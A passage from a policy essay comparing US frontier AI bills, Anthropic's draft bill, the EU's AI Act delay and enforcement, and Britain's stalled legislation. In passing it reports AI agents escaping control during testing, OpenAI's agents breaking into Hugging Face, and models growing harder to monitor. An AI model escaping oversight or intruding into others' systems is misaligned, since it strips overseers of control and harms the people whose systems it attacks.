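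The incidents may also have helped to create the majority that is now responding to them, though they were probably not decisive in a victory this large. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans.

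### Two versions of the FRONTIER Act

The July text set duties by size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The higher tiers depend on a company's figures for the past three years.

| **Tier** | **Revenue over three years** | **AI spending over three years** | **Added duties** |
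|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed body to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The licensed bodies, called independent verification organisations, would have reason to be strict. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This addresses a weakness of audits that companies buy, where a lenient auditor may get more business.

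The standard for adequate safeguards is less strict. They have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. This is the looser, Kaldor–Hicks kind of efficiency, since the people who would suffer the damage need not be the ones who benefit.

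Two other provisions favoured developers. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if new methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power. The bill also allowed the commerce secretary to stop a model only through an emergency order, after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing at the developer's request. After the Fable 5 recall, which came with little explanation, developers could see the value of such limits.

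Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A company just above the revenue threshold for the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one such fine would take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, the same fine would be less than 1 percent of revenue. The fine for defying an emergency order would be ten times as large, and defying one could also be a crime.

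Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report on the revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with its rivals.

| **Clause** | **July text** | **Revised version** | **What the change follows** |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | Overrides only less protective state laws | The election |
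| Incident reports | Four kinds of incident, including loss of control | Wider reporting | The summer's incidents |
| AI that helps build better AI | General duties on internal use | Specific disclosure and audits | Earlier warnings, then the election |
| Outside verification | Licensed private bodies | Licensed private bodies | No change |
| Stopping a model | Temporary emergency orders | Government can block dangerous models | No clear change |
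| Binding federal safety standards | None | None | No change |

The first row is the clearest evidence of a shift in power. The breach at Hugging Face gave no reason for state laws to survive a federal one. Critics had argued against pre-emption in June, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* repeated their case in July. Trahan changed the pre-emption clause only after an election that made Republican support less necessary. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by December, which suggests that the ceiling had been one of his conditions for supporting the bill.

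The wider incident reporting is closer to a repair. Events that summer had shown that companies could lose control of unreleased models without outsiders knowing, and before the election, supporters of reform in both parties had asked for more disclosure.

Either mechanism could explain the clause on self-improvement. Rep. Whitesides's office described a separate bill, which predated the election, as a direct response to the July letter from AI company employees. That bill would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, track how well AI systems can do AI research. So the idea came from a warning, but it entered the leading bill only after the midterms. To say how much the election mattered, we would need to know whether Obernolte would have accepted the clause in September.

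Either version could leave it unclear which state laws survive. Trahan's office said the July clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, but the clause barred states from imposing "new" obligations, which might not cover existing laws. Under a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law, a company could ask a court to strike down the whole law or only part of it.

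### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would do more than require companies to disclose and verify. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposed bill of the same name. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues describe how these two bills differ from the revised FRONTIER Act.

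| | **FRONTIER, revised** | **MONITOR** | **SAFE** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Private verification bodies | Private verification bodies | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Safety standards | No binding federal ones | Approval before release | Standards set by the government |
| Pace of development | Disclosure and audits of self-improvement | Not its main concern | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |
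| Status in early December | Bill awaiting revision | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require models to be tested before a company used them internally, and the summer's incidents happened during internal use. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If liability worked well, developers would have to take into account some of the harm that now falls on others, and careful developers would have less to fear from careless rivals.

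CAISI could also require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Officials had asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 and had spoken of approving Fable 5, while denying that anyone needed a licence. On the efficiency account, putting this approach into law would repair a real defect, because companies would know the rules in advance. Schiff had already supported compulsory independent monitors before the midterms (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), so the election may have helped his bill's chances more than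 it changed his opinion.

Maloy, a Republican from the same state as Fiefia, supports the SAFE AI Act, which is stricter than Trahan's bill and sets no ceiling on state laws. A caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen House members also includes Republicans. The number of seats each party holds is therefore only a rough measure of how much power supporters of AI regulation have.

### Companies that ask for rules

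The industry put large sums into political groups before the election. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The fund wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

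The election set back Leading the Future's main goal, pre-emption by Congress, which is now much less likely according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Wiener, whose two bills began the sequence of state laws, won a seat in the House. Still, the industry might have done even worse without the campaign money. Campaign funds can also discourage politicians from proposing a bill at all. That effect is hard to measure, as is the effect of a donation that only cancels out one from the other side.

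Companies can also influence policy without donating. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public, might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 control of information. These are opinions and don't measure how often capture happens. But the emphasis on agenda-setting fits the AI bills, because companies know more than legislators about their own models and can supply a draft before anyone else has one.

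Anthropic did this in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that the company gave to members of Congress. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours.

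The draft is more cautious about stopping a model. The government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

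One reading is that Anthropic wants a rule it can't safely adopt alone. A developer that pays for audits while its rivals do not is the lone strict developer in the assurance game, and a law would remove its fear of being undercut. This reading explains the parts of the draft that cost money, and it fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its criticism of purely voluntary commitments.

On the other reading, Anthropic is trying to protect itself. The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before it could stop anything. The court requirement would make another sudden recall like Fable 5's much harder. A ceiling on state laws would also protect Anthropic from stricter audits in Illinois or, later, in another state.

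Anthropic's proposal applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up below those thresholds would avoid the cost of complying, which if anything gives it an advantage. The usual suspicion that large companies seek rules to burden small rivals is therefore less convincing here.

Both readings can be true, since a company may sincerely want common rules and still write them to suit itself. But they imply different reactions to a strict law. A company that mainly wants to stop others from undercutting it should accept minimum standards and a government inspector as long as its rivals face them too. One that mainly wants protection should lose interest once a bill no longer limits state laws or the government's power to halt a model. Anthropic's response to the SAFE AI Act would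 therefore be better evidence of its main motive than its own draft.

### What can still stop a bill

The new majority doesn't take office until January, and bills that have not passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

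From January, most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the 56 Democrats will need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks this is probably possible for an AI bill, since several Republican senators already want action. Overriding a veto would be much harder. It would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

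Trump has opposed binding AI rules and remains president until January 2029. His veto gives him the kind of power Newsom had over SB 1047, and sponsors may again remove whatever he objects to most. An obvious demand would be a revived ceiling on state laws. But Democrats now have less reason to agree to one, because state laws stay in force if the talks fail. Before the midterms, opponents of state laws could hope that a friendlier Congress would remove them for little in return. They have lost that alternative, and in Knight's theory the side with the better alternative usually gets its terms.

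Democrats can also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill or one that funds the government. He would then have to accept the rules or risk losing the rest of the bill. This is most likely to work for narrow measures that already have support in both parties, such as incident reporting, because longer and stricter rules would give him more reason to refuse.

The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether federal rules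 should override state ones.

Committees are another obstacle because each wants to keep AI within its own jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it threatened their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position on it. The rival bills also give power to different departments, putting a kill switch under Homeland Security and model testing under Commerce. Members who agree that oversight has failed can therefore still block one another's remedies.

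The new majority can use some of its power without Trump's signature. Committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents, and House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A company can refuse such a request now, but from January it may face a subpoena. States can also act while Congress debates, since a law like Illinois's needs approval only from the state's own legislature and governor. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

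## Whether delay in Europe is repair or concession

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act while American legislators argued over whether to bind AI companies at all. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026, shortly before the largest set was due to apply, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the Omnibus changed

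The Act's most detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of what they do, such as identifying people from their faces or ranking job applicants. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must document these systems, make them robust and arrange for human oversight.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the duties for the first group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

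The delay will have some lasting effects. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirmed that the exemption covers new copies of the same model, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged.

The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designed the system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

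### The case for repair

The European Commission's proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gives practical reasons for the delay. Several countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards were unfinished. A standard translates a general duty, such as making a system robust, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without one, a company has to guess what the duty requires and may learn later that it guessed wrong. The rule had become more burdensome than legislators expected, which is what triggers change under the efficiency mechanism.

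The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) called the proposal "calibration, not capitulation", since authorities without staff or guidance could not have enforced much in August 2026 anyway.

But the Commission did not show that the gain exceeded the loss. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 per EU resident. The package passes the looser test of efficiency only if the lost protection is worth less than that to residents, or if benefits the Commission did not quantify make up the difference. The Commission published no estimate of the loss, and it declined to carry out an impact assessment because it saw no policy options that it "could meaningfully" test and compare.

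Governments had also caused part of the problem by missing their own deadlines. A government that dislikes a rule can be slow to prepare for it and then cite the lack of preparation as a reason for delay, like the developer whose lobbyists drag out negotiations until reform is too expensive. Some governments were probably disorganised instead, but the Commission would give the same reasons in either case.

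### The case for concession

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the trade association had led industry calls for changes since early 2025, well before the Commission proposed them, and published detailed recommendations that June. It wanted legislators to use the extra time to reconsider whether the Act worked at all, so finished standards alone would not have satisfied it. But companies would ask for relief from a costly rule whether the delay was repair or concession, so these requests don't show which it was.

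The evidence of American pressure is weaker. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google. That dispute was about a separate law on digital markets. It may have made the Commission more cautious, but it does not show that Washington shaped the Omnibus.

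The member states could influence the Omnibus more directly. The Commission asked for their views at meetings in June and September 2025, and the Omnibus could not pass without the Council, where they vote. According to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March.

The two sides had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq reports that they disagreed about how the Act should apply to products with their own safety laws. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law firm Garrigues notes that publication came "at the very last minute", on 24 July.

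The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final law. Its proposed date for marking AI-made content comes from Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

| **Subject** | **Commission's proposal** | **Final law** | **Effect of the change** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards or other support were ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates | More certain, but possibly later |
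| Staff knowledge of AI | Duty moves from companies to governments | Companies keep a weaker duty | Stricter |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | No longer required | Required, with fewer details | Stricter |
| Marking AI-made content from existing systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | Stricter |
| Intimate and child abuse images | No new ban | Two bans | Stricter |
| AI in machinery | No special treatment | Moves to the machinery law | Looser for now |
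| Other products with their own safety laws | Clearer procedures | Commission can limit duties where another law protects people equally well | Looser |

Legislators made four of these seven items stricter, which is hard to explain if they were simply giving in to industry. The timing may have helped those who wanted more protection. If the talks had failed, the original duties would have started on 2 August, so supporters of delay needed a deal more than their opponents did. In Knight's theory, the side that needs a deal less can ask for something in return for agreeing.

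The bans also had a separate cause. In January 2026, after the Commission had made its proposal, sexually explicit images made with the AI tool Grok spread on the platform X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened an investigation into X under another law that month. The bans came within months of this failure and addressed it directly, so they do well on two of the five tests for repair. They also faced little organised opposition, since few companies want to defend such images in public.

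The looser provisions look more like concessions. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table of the negotiating texts dated 8 May, shows the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council beside the agreed text. A passage on limiting duties for products covered by equivalent safety laws appears only in the agreed text, so it was probably a compromise in the dispute that had held up the deal.

Machinery makers received an exemption from most of the Act, although unfinished standards were a problem for every industry. The official reason is that the Act overlapped with the machinery law. That is plausible, but the same reason applies to other products. The Commission must write equivalent safety rules into the machinery law by August 2028. If those rules are much weaker than the Act's, the exemption will look less like a repair.

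### Why the model rules kept their date

The Omnibus did not change the start date for duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as chatbots. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

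The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, the day the first high-risk rules would have started. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The efficiency mechanism offers a simple explanation for the different treatment. The high-risk rules needed finished standards and working authorities in 27 countries. The model rules had a single enforcer, the Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice that set out how companies could comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, while Meta had refused.

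Under the conflict mechanism, the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules and left the model rules in place because of who would have borne the costs. High-risk rules affect many European companies, including manufacturers whose governments vote in the Council. Most of the leading model developers are American, so fewer governments there speak for them. If pressure from Washington had driven the Omnibus, we would expect the model rules to have been delayed first. That they were left in place is good evidence against a concession to Washington, though not against a concession to European industry.

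Readiness can't be the whole explanation either, because the AI Office was not especially ready. Its evaluation unit reportedly had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Keeping the date also required no vote, whereas removing it would have openly weakened the rules for the most powerful models. Weakening those rules became harder to defend after Mythos appeared in April and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But the Commission had left the date unchanged in November 2025, before either event.

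Unfinished preparations seem to explain the general delay fairly well, and bargaining power seems to explain the special terms for some products. If industry obtains a second postponement even though the standards are ready in 2027, it will be much harder to believe that delay is repair. The Commission is producing some of the missing guidance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for assessing a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

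### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

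By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the year's incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A company can be fined for misleading answers, and the AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are inadequate. No fine or restriction on a model seems to have followed by early December. American officials took almost the opposite approach in June, when they used a doubtful legal power to force Fable 5 off the market within days.

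The power to fine will affect companies only if they expect the Commission to use it. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it puts the chance of the maximum fine at 5 percent, the expected cost is €30 million, or little more than half a day's revenue. It might accept that risk to avoid delaying a model by a week.

This is why outside groups want early action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission before enforcement began, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In a later open letter, The Future Society and other groups asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build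 the capacity to check those reports.

We might learn whether fear of Trump has held the Commission back by watching whether it becomes bolder now that the midterms have weakened him. The November questions roughly fit that timing, but the incidents of the summer and autumn would have been reason enough to ask them anyway.

### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law to postpone. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The new government repeated the promise more cautiously in July 2024. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that neither the draft bill expected by the end of 2024 nor the consultation expected in late 2025 had appeared by March 2026.

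The summer's incidents did not change this. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government rejected a kill switch for AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Sobel's bill did not have the government's support, and such bills rarely become law without it.

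Ministers instead keep promising to act if they need to. In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain could legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. In October he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

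On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his proposals, which include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. But he wants countries to agree on them at a summit in November 2027, and the announcement does not mention a frontier AI bill.

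Labour has had a majority throughout, so no veto explains the delay. The voluntary system may seem good enough that a British law would add little. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports Narayan's claim that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Britain also gets some benefit from the EU's rules without passing its own, because a developer that improves its safety practices to comply with EU law will probably use them for British customers too.

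But ministers may also feel too weak to legislate. They want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has access to models only because companies allow it. The companies don't fully control that access either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting the latest models. Testing had resumed by October.

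Burnham's preference for an international agreement fits an assurance game among governments. But the EU already enforces binding rules on model developers, so Britain would not be acting alone.

Meanwhile, the arrangement is drifting, meaning that it covers less even though it hasn't changed. Tests before release made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with a finished model, but they do less about agents that escape while a company is still testing them, as OpenAI's did in July. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute itself has warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

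The drift is more in the law than in the government's effort. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks, and the government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control. That bill mainly regulates essential services such as health, energy and water, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are still considering how AI incidents should be reported, and Polo notes that a duty might apply only to the victims. In that case, a hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent would have to report the attack, but the company that lost control of the agent would not.
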